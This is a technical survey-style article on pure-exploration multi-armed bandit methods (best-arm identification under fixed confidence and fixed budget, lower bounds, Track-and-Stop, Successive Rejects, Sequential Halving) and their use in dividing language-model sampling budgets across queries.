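# Pure-exploration bandit algorithms and the allocation of language-model test-time compute

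## Repeated sampling, bandit problems and what pure exploration means

In a multi-armed bandit problem, one chooses repeatedly among several options whose payoffs are random and whose average payoffs are unknown. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the best-known version, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible. In pure exploration, the aim is to answer a question about the options, such as which is best on average or which exceed a threshold, and the rewards collected while sampling do not count. Statisticians have worked on such questions since the 1950s. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same ideas to language models, where an operator has to divide a limited number of model responses among many queries (questions or tasks).

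### Sampling a model more than once

A language model normally picks each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution, so the same query can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, after its training is finished. Using more of it can improve the output, typically without any lasting change to the model (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*). *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes a sequential form, in which the model reasons for longer or revises its work, from a parallel form, in which it produces several candidates and some rule chooses among them. Bandit methods belong with the parallel form, where the natural unit of compute is one complete response. OpenAI has used the parallel form commercially, offering its GPT-5 reasoning model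 in ChatGPT with a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro that runs on parallel test-time compute.

The pass rate p of a query is the probability that a single response to it is correct. If the responses are independent, the probability that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A query with a pass rate of 10% has a 65% chance of at least one correct response in ten, and needs 44 responses for a 99% chance. Coverage is the share of queries with at least one correct response among those sampled, and its expected value is the average of this probability over the queries. Evaluators often call this average pass@k, where k is the number of responses per query. They can estimate it for different values of k from the same n responses to each query, by calculating the fraction of all k-response subsets that contain a correct response.

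In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250. The much weaker Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems, but needed 10,000 attempts per problem.

The average pass rate predicts these curves poorly. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, which has an average pass rate of 27% on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark of competition mathematics. If every problem had that pass rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The actual pass rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Extra responses therefore help much more on some queries than on others, which is why their allocation is worth studying.

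Coverage counts a query as solved even if nobody can tell which response is correct. Accuracy is a stricter measure. It is the share of queries for which the single selected final answer is correct, so it depends on a rule for selecting that answer. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N responses, a verifier scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Self-consistency, or majority vote, needs no verifier and returns the most frequent final answer among the responses.

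A verifier is whatever scores a response. Answer keys and proof checkers are exact verifiers. Unit tests for code are exact only if they catch every wrong program, and Iyengar counts them among the verifiers that err in practice. Learned verifiers are either reward models trained to score responses or language models acting as judges. With an exact verifier, accuracy equals coverage, because the system can recognise a correct response whenever it has one. With a learned verifier, accuracy usually falls short of coverage, sometimes far short. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) drew 16 responses to each of 441 hard geometry problems. A single response was correct 24.2% of the time and coverage reached 68.9%, but a vote weighted by a trained verifier's scores picked the right answer on only 38.0% of problems. Drawing more samples does not always close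 the gap. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of responses per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest accuracy gain from any of their selection methods, which included majority voting and reward models, was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Majority voting also needs many responses when the correct answer has only a small lead. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the correct answer is the model's most likely answer and leads the runner-up by a margin m in probability, majority voting needs on the order of 1/m² responses to select it reliably, because random fluctuations in the counts can hide a small lead. Best-of-N needs only about 1/m, provided the verifier ranks the correct answer first, because one correct response is enough. For a margin of 0.1, that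 is roughly 100 responses for majority voting and 10 for best-of-N, ignoring a factor that depends on the desired reliability. If a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, additional votes make a wrong result more certain.

There is fairly good evidence that repeated sampling is a sensible way to use compute with small models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods of planning, self-criticism and debate with plain majority voting, using the same number of tokens, on mathematics questions and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. None of the 36 comparisons found a method reliably better than voting, and ten found one reliably worse. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Malach, 2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem, selected by tests, essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on one coding benchmark and beat it on three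 others.

*MaxProof* (Cheng, 2026) reports a score of 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad for a system that generates a population of proofs and selects one by tournament, though it also repairs proofs along the way. With a large budget, agents that communicate can do better than independent ones. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. A team of agents that shared findings as they worked matched the success rate of about four times as many isolated agents. This advantage depended on ample compute and clear feedback, and without those, independent agents could do better.

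### Arms, pulls and how much a sample reveals

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) sets out the standard formal model. There are K options, called arms, and arm i has an unknown reward distribution with mean μᵢ. Each pull of an arm yields one independent sample from its distribution. A pure-exploration strategy consists of a sampling rule that picks the next arm based on the results so far, a stopping rule that ends the sampling, and a recommendation rule that turns the results into an answer.

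The question's difficulty depends mainly on the arms' gaps. An arm's gap Δᵢ is the distance between its mean μᵢ and the value the algorithm must distinguish it from. When the goal is to find the best arm, a weaker arm's gap is Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, where μ* is the highest mean. In a threshold problem, the gap is the distance from μᵢ to the threshold.

The theory usually assumes that rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution of some fixed width. Rewards between 0 and 1 always meet this condition, including a verifier's verdicts when coded as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Under this assumption, an algorithm can put a confidence interval around each sample mean, using a procedure whose intervals contain the true mean with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%.

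Hoeffding's inequality gives the width of such an interval for rewards between 0 and 1. After n pulls of one arm, the probability that the sample mean is more than ε away from the true mean is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting ε = 0.1 and the probability to 5% gives n = ln(40)/0.02, or about 185 pulls. Halving ε quadruples the number, to 738, while keeping ε = 0.1 and cutting the error probability from 5% to 1% raises it only to 265. To separate an arm from its rival, an algorithm has to estimate means to within roughly the gap Δᵢ, so the factor 1/ε² leads to the sums of 1/Δᵢ² that appear throughout the literature.

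The number of samples needed to tell two arms apart depends on the means themselves as well as the gap between them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P, Q) measures how quickly samples from a distribution P reveal that they do not come from Q. It is the average, over samples from P, of the logarithm of the sample's probability under P divided by its probability under Q, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. For arms that return 0 or 1, the divergence between means of 0.5 and 0.6 is about 0.020, and between means of 0.01 and 0.11 about 0.081. Both gaps are 0.1, but each sample provides about four times as much evidence in the second case, because an arm that almost never returns 1 is easy to tell from one that sometimes does. Sharper bounds therefore use divergences in place of squared gaps.

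### Why exploration is not reward collection

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that, beyond a certain point, collecting reward conflicts with finding the best arm, even though an algorithm has to find that arm to collect the most reward. They compared two measures of loss. Cumulative regret Rₙ is the sum, over all n pulls, of the difference between μ* and the mean of the arm pulled. Simple regret rₙ is the difference between μ* and the mean of the arm that the algorithm recommends at the end.

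In one of their examples, a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who receives the inferior treatment is a real loss, so cumulative regret is the right measure. In another, a manufacturer testing formulas for a skin cream before launch cares about the product it will eventually sell, and a poor formula costs no more to test than a good one.

The theorem concerns three or more arms that pay 0 or 1, with distinct means, none of them equal to 1. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected cumulative regret below a constant times some function f(n) on every problem of this kind. Then for some ordering of the arms, its expected simple regret is at least (Δ/2)·exp(−D·f(n)), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best arm and a weaker one and D is a constant that depends on the arms. The qualifier "for some ordering" is needed because an algorithm that always names the first arm has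 zero simple regret when that arm happens to be best.

The best achievable growth of cumulative regret is logarithmic, and the UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm attains it by always pulling the arm whose confidence interval has the highest upper end. With f(n) = ln n, the bound implies that UCB's simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of n, such as 1/n^D. Uniform allocation, which pulls all arms equally often and picks the one with the highest sample mean, has very high cumulative regret. But its simple regret is at most the sum, over the weaker arms, of Δᵢ·exp(−Δᵢ²·⌊n/K⌋), which falls exponentially. Doubling n multiplies 1/n^D by a fixed factor but squares an exponential term such as exp(−cn).

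The reason is that the best arm sometimes begins with a long run of zeros and looks poor. An algorithm with low cumulative regret can pull a poor-looking arm only about ln n times, so a run of that length is enough to make it pick the wrong arm. Such a run has probability (1 − μ*)^(c·ln n) for some constant c, which falls only as a power of n. If the algorithm instead pulls every arm in proportion to n, the run of zeros must also grow in proportion to n, and its probability falls exponentially.

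The theorem matters only for large n, as Bubeck and colleagues stress, so it does not show that uniform allocation is always the best way to explore. In their simulations with 20 arms, UCB sampling beat uniform allocation at moderate numbers of pulls, because uniform allocation gives each arm only a twentieth of the pulls while UCB soon concentrates on the strong candidates. By the time uniform allocation overtakes UCB, simple regret is usually tiny, even below computer precision. A good exploration algorithm should therefore adapt to the results it observes, but it should drop doubtful arms more slowly than an algorithm designed to maximize reward during sampling.

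### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

Most papers on pure exploration use the probability of a wrong answer to evaluate an algorithm. This measure is cruder than simple regret because it counts a nearly optimal choice and a poor one as equal errors. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two settings. In the fixed-confidence setting, the user chooses a permitted error probability δ, say 5%, and the algorithm must answer correctly with probability at least 1 − δ on every problem in the class under study. The algorithm decides when to stop, so the number of pulls is random, and the aim is to keep the expected number small. In the fixed-budget setting, the user sets the number of pulls T in advance, and the aim is to keep the error probability small. When the gaps between arms are narrow, the algorithm needs more pulls in the first setting and is more likely to err in the second.

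An operator with a batch of queries and a spending limit is closer to the fixed-budget setting. Suppose there are 100 queries and money for 1,000 responses. Uniform allocation gives every query the same number of responses, in this case ten. A query with a 90% pass rate will probably have a correct response after the first, and the other nine then add nothing. At a 5% pass rate, ten responses include a correct one only 40% of the time, so those nine extra responses could help there. Responses to a query that the model cannot solve at all are wasted.

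The operator does not know which queries are hard. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating every pass rate to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would take about 18,500 responses, many times the budget. One way around this is to train a separate model to predict difficulty. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, instead proposed treating each query as an arm and using the scores of the responses already sampled to guide the allocation. With either approach, the operator must decide after every response which query should get the next one.

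## Finding the best arm at a chosen confidence

In fixed-confidence best-arm identification, an algorithm must correctly identify, with probability at least 1 − δ, the arm with the highest mean reward. This guarantee must hold for every problem in a given class, such as all sets of arms that pay 0 or 1 and have a single best arm. Such an algorithm is called δ-correct or, in many papers, δ-PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The goal is a δ-correct algorithm with a small E[τ], where τ is the number of pulls before the algorithm stops.

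This setting is worth studying first, even for an operator with a fixed budget, because its theory is more complete and its confidence intervals and elimination rules also appear in methods for dividing responses among queries.

The best arm has to be unique, because no amount of sampling can separate two tied arms. Uniqueness is unnecessary if the user will accept any arm whose mean is within a tolerance ε of the highest.

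All the algorithms below are illustrated with the same example. Arms A, B and C give rewards of 0 or 1 with means of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the permitted error probability is 5%. B's mean is 0.1 below A's and C's is 0.2 below, so their gaps are 0.1 and 0.2. A is the best arm, so its gap is the distance to the second-best arm, also 0.1.

### Successive elimination

The oldest adaptive approach samples all arms equally and drops each one when it is clearly worse than the leader. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to Paulson (1964). The version usually taught comes from *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006).

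In each round, the algorithm pulls every surviving arm once. After t rounds, each survivor has t pulls and a confidence interval that extends a distance α_t on either side of its sample mean, where

α_t = √( ln(cKt²/δ) / t ),

K is the initial number of arms, and c is a constant greater than 4. The algorithm then drops every arm whose sample mean is at least 2α_t below the highest one, where the arm's interval no longer overlaps the interval of the arm with the highest mean. It stops when one arm is left and returns that arm.

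The formula includes t² because the algorithm checks its intervals after every round, and each check is another chance of error. With this term, the probability that an interval misses its arm's true mean in round t falls at least as fast as 1/t², so these probabilities add up to less than δ over all arms and rounds. As long as every interval contains its arm's true mean, the algorithm cannot drop the best arm.

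The same intervals determine how long a weaker arm survives. If all of them hold, the sample mean of the best arm exceeds that of arm i by at least Δᵢ − 2α_t. Arm i must therefore be out by the time Δᵢ − 2α_t reaches 2α_t, which happens when α_t has shrunk to a quarter of the gap. Since α_t shrinks roughly as 1/√t, this takes on the order of 1/Δᵢ² pulls, multiplied by a logarithm, ln(K/(δΔᵢ)). The best arm stays in for as long as its last rival. Adding up the arms gives the standard measure of difficulty for best-arm identification,

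H = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ².

In the example, A and B contribute 100 each and C contributes 25, for a total of 225. Nearly nine tenths of the work goes into separating A from B. If B's mean were 0.45 instead of 0.4, the terms would be 400, 400 and 25, and the problem would be almost four times as hard.

The actual pull counts are much larger than 225. With c = 5 and sample means close to the true ones, the algorithm drops C after about 2,100 rounds and B after about 9,600, for a total of about 21,300 pulls. The guarantee allows about 96,000 pulls because it must also cover runs in which the sample means are at the edges of their intervals.

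These figures show how many extra pulls the algorithm needs because it does not know the gaps. Even-Dar and colleagues also analyse a naive method that pulls every arm the same number of times, fixed in advance, and picks the arm with the highest sample mean. If the user knew that the smallest gap was 0.1, (2/Δ²)·ln(2K/δ) pulls per arm would be enough, or about 2,900 in total. Successive elimination does not require the user to know the smallest gap, and its advantage grows when many arms are far behind the leader and drop out early.

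When an error of ε is acceptable, the same paper presents median elimination, which drops the worse half of the arms in each round. It needs on the order of (K/ε²)·ln(1/δ) pulls, which matches the worst-case lower bound up to a constant. But it uses as many pulls on easy problems, where the gaps between arms are wide, as on hard ones.

### Sampling the two arms in dispute

The algorithm never restores an arm it has eliminated. In the rare runs where a confidence interval fails, it may drop the best arm, and if the remaining arms are nearly tied, it may keep sampling for a very long time. Even-Dar and colleagues' bound on the number of samples therefore holds with probability 1 − δ and does not cover the average over all runs.

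*PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits* (Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues, 2012) removed this weakness with LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds), an algorithm that never discards an arm. LUCB first pulls every arm once. In each later round, it compares the leader, which has the highest sample mean, with the challenger, which has the highest upper confidence bound among the other arms. If the challenger's upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by less than ε, the algorithm stops and returns the leader. Otherwise it pulls both arms once and recalculates. In round t, the confidence interval for an arm with u pulls has half-width √(ln(5Kt⁴/(4δ))/(2u)).

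The stopping rule alone guarantees a correct answer, whichever arms the algorithm samples. The sampling rule only makes the algorithm stop sooner, by concentrating pulls on the two arms whose order is most in doubt. In the example, with ε set to 0, a run with typical sample means takes around 17,000 pulls, of which only about 900 go to C. LUCB pulls C only while C's upper bound is above B's, whereas successive elimination keeps pulling C until C's interval no longer overlaps A's.

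Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues bound the expected number of pulls, including runs that end in a mistake, by 292·H·ln(H/δ) + 16, where any gap smaller than ε/2 counts as ε/2 in H. For H = 225 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 550,000 pulls, more than thirty times the number in a typical run. Such bounds show how the number of pulls grows with narrower gaps and more arms, but they are of little use for estimating how many samples to take.

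### How many samples any algorithm needs

No algorithm can avoid the dependence on 1/Δ². The proof uses a technique called change of measure, which compares how one algorithm behaves on two problems with different correct answers.

Suppose the true means are μ = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), and consider an alternative λ in which some other arm is best. A δ-correct algorithm must name A with probability at least 95% under μ and at most 5% under λ. Its behaviour can differ only if the rewards it sees differ, and the only informative pulls are those of arms whose means are not the same in the two problems. Write d(x, y) for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between an arm with mean x and one with mean y. Each pull of arm a then supplies d(μₐ, λₐ) of evidence on average. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the total has to satisfy

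Σₐ E[Nₐ]·d(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where Nₐ is the number of pulls of arm a and kl(δ, 1 − δ) is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability δ and one that does so with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05 it is 2.65, and for small δ it is close to ln(1/δ).

The simplest alternatives change one arm's mean. Raising B's mean to just above 0.5 makes B the best arm, and only pulls of B can reveal the change. Each pull supplies d(0.4, 0.5) ≈ 0.020 of evidence on average, so the algorithm must pull B at least 2.65/0.020 ≈ 132 times on average. By the same argument, it must pull C at least 32 times on average and A at least 130 times, since A's mean could be just below 0.4. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², the divergence is (x − y)²/(2σ²), so the minimum average number of pulls of arm a is 2σ²/Δₐ² times the required evidence. The inverse squared gaps therefore come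 from the problem itself, not from the use of confidence intervals.

These requirements add up to 294 pulls, but the true minimum is higher. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) pointed out in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* that the algorithm must rule out all alternatives at once, including those in which several means move. If A falls and B rises until they meet near 0.45, each mean moves only half as far as it would alone. Each pull of either arm then supplies only about a quarter as much evidence, because evidence depends roughly on the square of the distance.

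To turn this into a bound, let wₐ be the share of pulls that goes to arm a, so that E[Nₐ] = wₐ·E[τ]. The inequality must hold for the alternative that is hardest to detect, and the best an algorithm can do is to choose shares that make even this alternative as easy to detect as possible. Hence every δ-correct algorithm satisfies

E[τ] ≥ T*(μ)·kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σₐ wₐ·d(μₐ, λₐ).

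The maximum is over all ways of dividing the pulls among the arms, and the minimum is over all problems with a different best arm. One can read the formula as a game in which one player divides the pulls and an opponent, seeing the division, picks the alternative problem that is hardest to distinguish from the true one. The division that attains the maximum, w*, gives the ideal sampling proportions, and an algorithm can reach the bound only by following them.

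For two arms with normally distributed rewards, variance 1 and means Δ apart, the game has a simple solution. If a share w of the pulls goes to the first arm, the hardest alternative moves both means to their weighted average wμ₁ + (1 − w)μ₂, then shifts them very slightly to reverse their order. The evidence per pull is then w(1 − w)Δ²/2. An equal split maximises this at Δ²/8, so T* = 8/Δ². For means 0.5 apart, T* = 32, and at δ = 0.05 any correct algorithm needs at least 32 × 2.65 ≈ 85 pulls on average. Considering only alternatives that change one arm would give a lower bound half as large.

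Solving the problem numerically for arms A, B and C gives T* ≈ 211 and a minimum of about 560 pulls at δ = 0.05. The ideal shares are about 47% each for A and B and 6.5% for C. At these shares, the evidence that B is not best equals the evidence that C is not best. Ideal proportions always balance the evidence in this way, because otherwise some pulls of the arm with more evidence against it could be put to better use on other arms.

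T* has no simple formula for more than two arms, but Garivier and Kaufmann prove that for normally distributed rewards it lies between 2σ²H and 4σ²H, where H is the sum of inverse squared gaps. H therefore approximates the difficulty of a problem well.

The sum is less informative about how to sample. Every comparison involves the best arm, so it should get extra pulls when it has many rivals. With 100 arms that have normal rewards, 99 of them tied for second, the ideal proportions give the best arm about ten times as many pulls as each of the others. The minimum number of pulls is then 40% lower than with equal shares. But the best arm's ideal share is not always the largest. For three arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and means of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the ideal shares are 39%, 42% and 19%.

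### Track-and-Stop

The ideal proportions depend on the arms' means, which the algorithm does not know. After each pull, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop calculates the proportions that would be ideal if the current sample means were exactly right, then pulls the arm furthest behind its target.

As an exception, if any arm has fewer than √t − K/2 pulls after t total pulls, the algorithm pulls the least-sampled arm next. Without this forced exploration, a few unlucky early results could give an arm a tiny target share, and the algorithm would never collect the data to correct the mistake. Garivier and Kaufmann report that the forced pulls seldom matter in practice. But when the second- and third-best arms are tied, an algorithm without forced pulls has a positive probability of never stopping.

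To decide when to stop, the algorithm measures how strongly its data contradict every alternative answer:

Z(t) = min over λ of Σₐ Nₐ(t)·d(μ̂ₐ, λₐ),

where μ̂ₐ is the sample mean of arm a and λ ranges over all problems in which the current leader is not best. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. It compares how well the sample means explain the data with how well the most favourable rival explanation does. For rewards of 0 or 1, the algorithm stops when Z(t) exceeds ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), and it returns the arm with the highest sample mean. As with LUCB, the stopping rule limits the error probability to δ whatever the sampling rule.

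As t grows, the sample means approach the true means and the shares of pulls approach the ideal ones, so Z(t) comes close to t/T*. The algorithm therefore stops when t is about T*·ln(2t(K − 1)/δ). As δ approaches 0, ln(1/δ) becomes much larger than the other parts of the logarithm, and the ratio of E[τ] to ln(1/δ) approaches T*. By the lower bound, no δ-correct algorithm can have a smaller limit. As Goldberger (2026) puts it in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, the fixed-confidence problem has a complete answer in this sense, whereas with a fixed budget and three or more arms no single algorithm can be optimal on every problem.

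### Performance at ordinary error rates

The optimality result concerns the limit as δ approaches 0, but few users want an error probability near 0. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is only about 3, and the terms that the limit ignores can be larger. For arms A, B and C, solving t = T*·ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) gives about 2,590 pulls, 4.6 times the minimum of 560. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, it gives about 7,030 pulls, compared with a minimum of about 4,870. The excess doesn't fall to 10% until δ is around 10⁻⁵⁰. The calculation favors the algorithm by assuming accurate estimates and ideal proportions from the first pull.

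Measured results are better than this suggests. Garivier and Kaufmann ran five algorithms 3,000 times each at δ = 0.1 on two problems with rewards of 0 or 1. The arms had means of 0.5, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.4 in problem 1, and 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18 in problem 2. KL-LUCB and KL-Racing are versions of LUCB and successive elimination that get tighter intervals by using KL divergence instead of Hoeffding's inequality. Chernoff-Racing eliminates arms in rounds, using the same likelihood ratio as Track-and-Stop.

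| Algorithm | Average pulls, problem 1 | Average pulls, problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop, experimental sampling rule | 3,968 | 1,370 |
| Track-and-Stop, as described above | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Chernoff-Racing | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| KL-Racing | 9,590 | 3,334 |

On problem 1, most of the reduction in pulls comes from the stopping test. Replacing separate confidence intervals with a likelihood ratio cuts the number of pulls elimination needs from 9,590 to 4,516, and tracking the ideal proportions saves only another tenth. On problem 2 the proportions matter much more. The four weaker arms are so close together that elimination samples them all about equally for a long time, while the ideal shares run from 34% for the best arm to 10% for the worst. Elimination also has to pull its last two arms equally often, so it cannot reach the lower bound unless the ideal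 shares for those two happen to be equal.

The lower bound at δ = 0.1 is about 1,740 pulls for problem 1 and 575 for problem 2, so even Track-and-Stop used more than twice the minimum. Its results also seem to rely on a less cautious stopping rule than the proven one. With the proven threshold, ln(2t(K − 1)/δ), problem 1 should take more than 13,000 pulls. An average near 4,000 fits a lower threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann mention but had not proved δ-correct, ln((ln t + 1)/δ). Their simulations suggested that even this threshold is more cautious than necessary. A user who wants the proven guarantee would have to give up much of the measured saving.

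For years there was also no proven upper bound on the number of samples the original Track-and-Stop needs at a given δ. Early estimates are noisy, and the target proportions can swing widely with them, which makes the first part of a run hard to analyse. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of (Sticky) Track-and-Stop* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2025) gave the first such bounds, for the algorithm with only minor changes. Earlier researchers had obtained guarantees by altering the sampling rule, for example by sampling more uniformly while data were scarce. But according to Poiani and colleagues, the original did better than that variant on every problem where the variant's designers compared the two.

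A bound that holds for every δ can still be far from the number of samples actually needed. *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2026) cites such a bound for Sticky Track-and-Stop, an extension of Track-and-Stop to questions with several correct answers. The bound adds K²/Δ⁴ to the usual ln(1/δ)/Δ². With three arms, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the usual term is about 300 and the added one is 90,000, before constants. Because the added term does not depend on δ, it disappears from results about the limit as δ approaches 0. Li and Cheung note that it has no counterpart in the known lower bounds and makes the bound loose.

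Some problems, though, do require extra samples at moderate δ. In *The Simulator*, Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) studied a case in which the algorithm is given constraints on the means in advance, and proved that any algorithm needs substantially more samples at moderate confidence than the δ → 0 formula implies. With such constraints, the final check can take few samples once the algorithm has identified which arm to check, but the number of samples needed to find that arm does not shrink when the user accepts a larger δ.

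## Finding the best arm with a fixed number of samples

With a fixed budget, an algorithm has T pulls and must choose an arm when they run out, even if the two leading arms are still close. It does not have to show that its choice is reliable, whereas a fixed-confidence algorithm may have the right arm in the lead for thousands of pulls before its data justify stopping.

A fixed-confidence algorithm finishes after about T pulls if δ is chosen correctly, but the right δ depends on the gaps, which the user does not know. In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore try several values of δ. Their method splits the budget into equal stages, starts with a very small δ and takes its square root at each new stage. With five stages ending at 1/2, the values are 1/65,536, 1/256, 1/16, 1/4 and 1/2. The method cuts off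 any run that does not finish within its stage and returns the answer from the first run that does.

If the original algorithm needs A·ln(1/δ) pulls, where A depends on the arms, the converted one needs the same number up to logarithmic factors, so a fixed budget makes the problem harder by at most those factors. Much of the theory of fixed budgets is about these factors because they affect the exponent of the error probability. For example, dividing an exponent of 9 by 3 raises the error probability from about 0.01% (e⁻⁹) to 5% (e⁻³).

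### Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving

The standard fixed-budget algorithms drop arms on a timetable that depends only on K and T. In 2010, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed Successive Rejects in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*. It has K − 1 phases. In each phase, it pulls the surviving arms equally often, and at the end it drops the one with the lowest sample mean. The last survivor is the answer. By the end of phase k, each surviving arm has had

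n_k = (T − K) / (L·(K + 1 − k)) pulls, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

The constant L, which is within 1/2 of ln K, keeps the total within the budget.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduced Sequential Halving, which drops half of the remaining arms after each round. It divides the budget equally among log₂K rounds (rounded up) and, within each round, equally among the surviving arms. With 8 arms and 240 pulls, there are three rounds of 80 pulls. Each arm gets 10 pulls in the first round, the four survivors get 20 more each in the second, and the two finalists get 40 more each in the third, for a total of 70 each. With the same budget, Successive Rejects drops its first six arms after 14, 15, 18, 21, 27 and 35 pulls and compares the last two after 53 each. Uniform allocation would give every arm 30.

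The error bound for these algorithms uses a relative of H, the sum of inverse squared gaps. Number the arms from best to worst, so that Δ₍ᵢ₎ is the gap of the i-th best arm, with the best arm's gap equal to that of the runner-up. Then

H2 = maxᵢ i/Δ₍ᵢ₎².

For arms A, B and C from the previous section, with means of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the candidates are 100, 200 and 75, so H2 = 200, while H = 225. In general, H2 ≤ H ≤ ln(2K) × H2, and H2 = H when all gaps are the same.

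Audibert and colleagues prove that Successive Rejects names the wrong arm with probability at most

(K(K − 1)/2)·exp(−(T − K)/(L·H2)),

which is of order exp(−T/(H2·log K)). The proof is short. During phase k, at least one of the k worst arms is still present, because the algorithm has dropped only k − 1 arms. It can drop the best arm at the end of the phase only if the best arm's sample mean is no higher than that arm's. By Hoeffding's inequality, a given arm with gap Δ catches up with the best arm after n_k pulls each with probability at most exp(−n_k·Δ²). The smallest gap among the k worst arms is Δ₍ᵢ₎ with i = K + 1 − k, and n_k is proportional to 1/i. The exponent is therefore at least (T − K)/L multiplied by Δ₍ᵢ₎²/i, and the smallest possible value of Δ₍ᵢ₎²/i is 1/H2. Adding up the phases gives the bound. Sequential Halving has the same rate up to a constant factor.

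With 1,000 pulls to divide among A, B and C, Successive Rejects pulls each arm 250 times, drops one, and pulls the other two 124 more times each. The bound on its error probability is 7%, but a normal approximation gives an actual probability of about 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for uniform allocation. Lowering the bound to 5% takes about 1,095 pulls, less than half the roughly 2,590 that Track-and-Stop would need with its proven stopping threshold. But a user has to know H2, and therefore the gaps, to calculate that 1,095 pulls are enough.

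Audibert and colleagues also simulated Successive Rejects on seven sets of 4 to 30 arms with rewards of 0 or 1, mostly with budgets close to H. It made substantially fewer errors than uniform allocation on all seven sets, and it also beat a version of successive elimination adapted to a fixed budget. The proven bound on the error probability of Successive Rejects exceeds 1 in all of these runs and so guarantees nothing, which leaves the simulations as the evidence that it works at such budgets.

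The probability of missing the single best arm is a harsh measure when many arms are nearly as good. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, studied the probability that Sequential Halving returns an arm more than ε below the best. In their bound, a smaller quantity replaces H2:

H2(ε) = (1/g(ε/2))·max over i > g(ε) of i/Δ₍ᵢ₎²,

where g(x) is the number of arms within x of the best. Suppose there are 100 arms and the 99 weaker ones have gaps of 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 1. H2 is 5,000, but H2(0.1) is only about 180. With 1,000 arms spread evenly over the same range, H2 rises to 500,000 and H2(0.1) only to about 200, because the number of acceptable arms grows along with the number of bad ones. The algorithm does not need to know ε. It does need enough pulls for the bound to apply, on the order of 900 in the first case and 9,900 in the second, ignoring logarithmic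 factors.

### The cost of not knowing H

A user who knows H can avoid the log K factor with UCB-E, a second algorithm from Audibert and colleagues. It always pulls the arm with the highest sample mean plus √(a/s), where s is the number of times that arm has been pulled. If a is about 0.7·T/H, the error probability is at most about 2TK·exp(−T/(18H)).

Estimating H during sampling is risky. If the estimate is too high, the algorithm explores too little, and a best arm that starts badly may never be pulled enough to correct its low sample mean. If it is too low, the algorithm gives weak arms pulls that would be more useful on the leading arms. With one setting of its exploration rate, a version of UCB-E that estimates H as it samples did better than Successive Rejects in all of the simulations, but it has no proven guarantee.

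Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no algorithm can achieve exp(−T/H) without knowing H. For large enough budgets, every algorithm has an error probability of at least (1/6)·exp(−400·T/(H·ln K)) on some problem. Many researchers had expected a better algorithm to achieve exp(−T/H), as the fixed-confidence results suggested.

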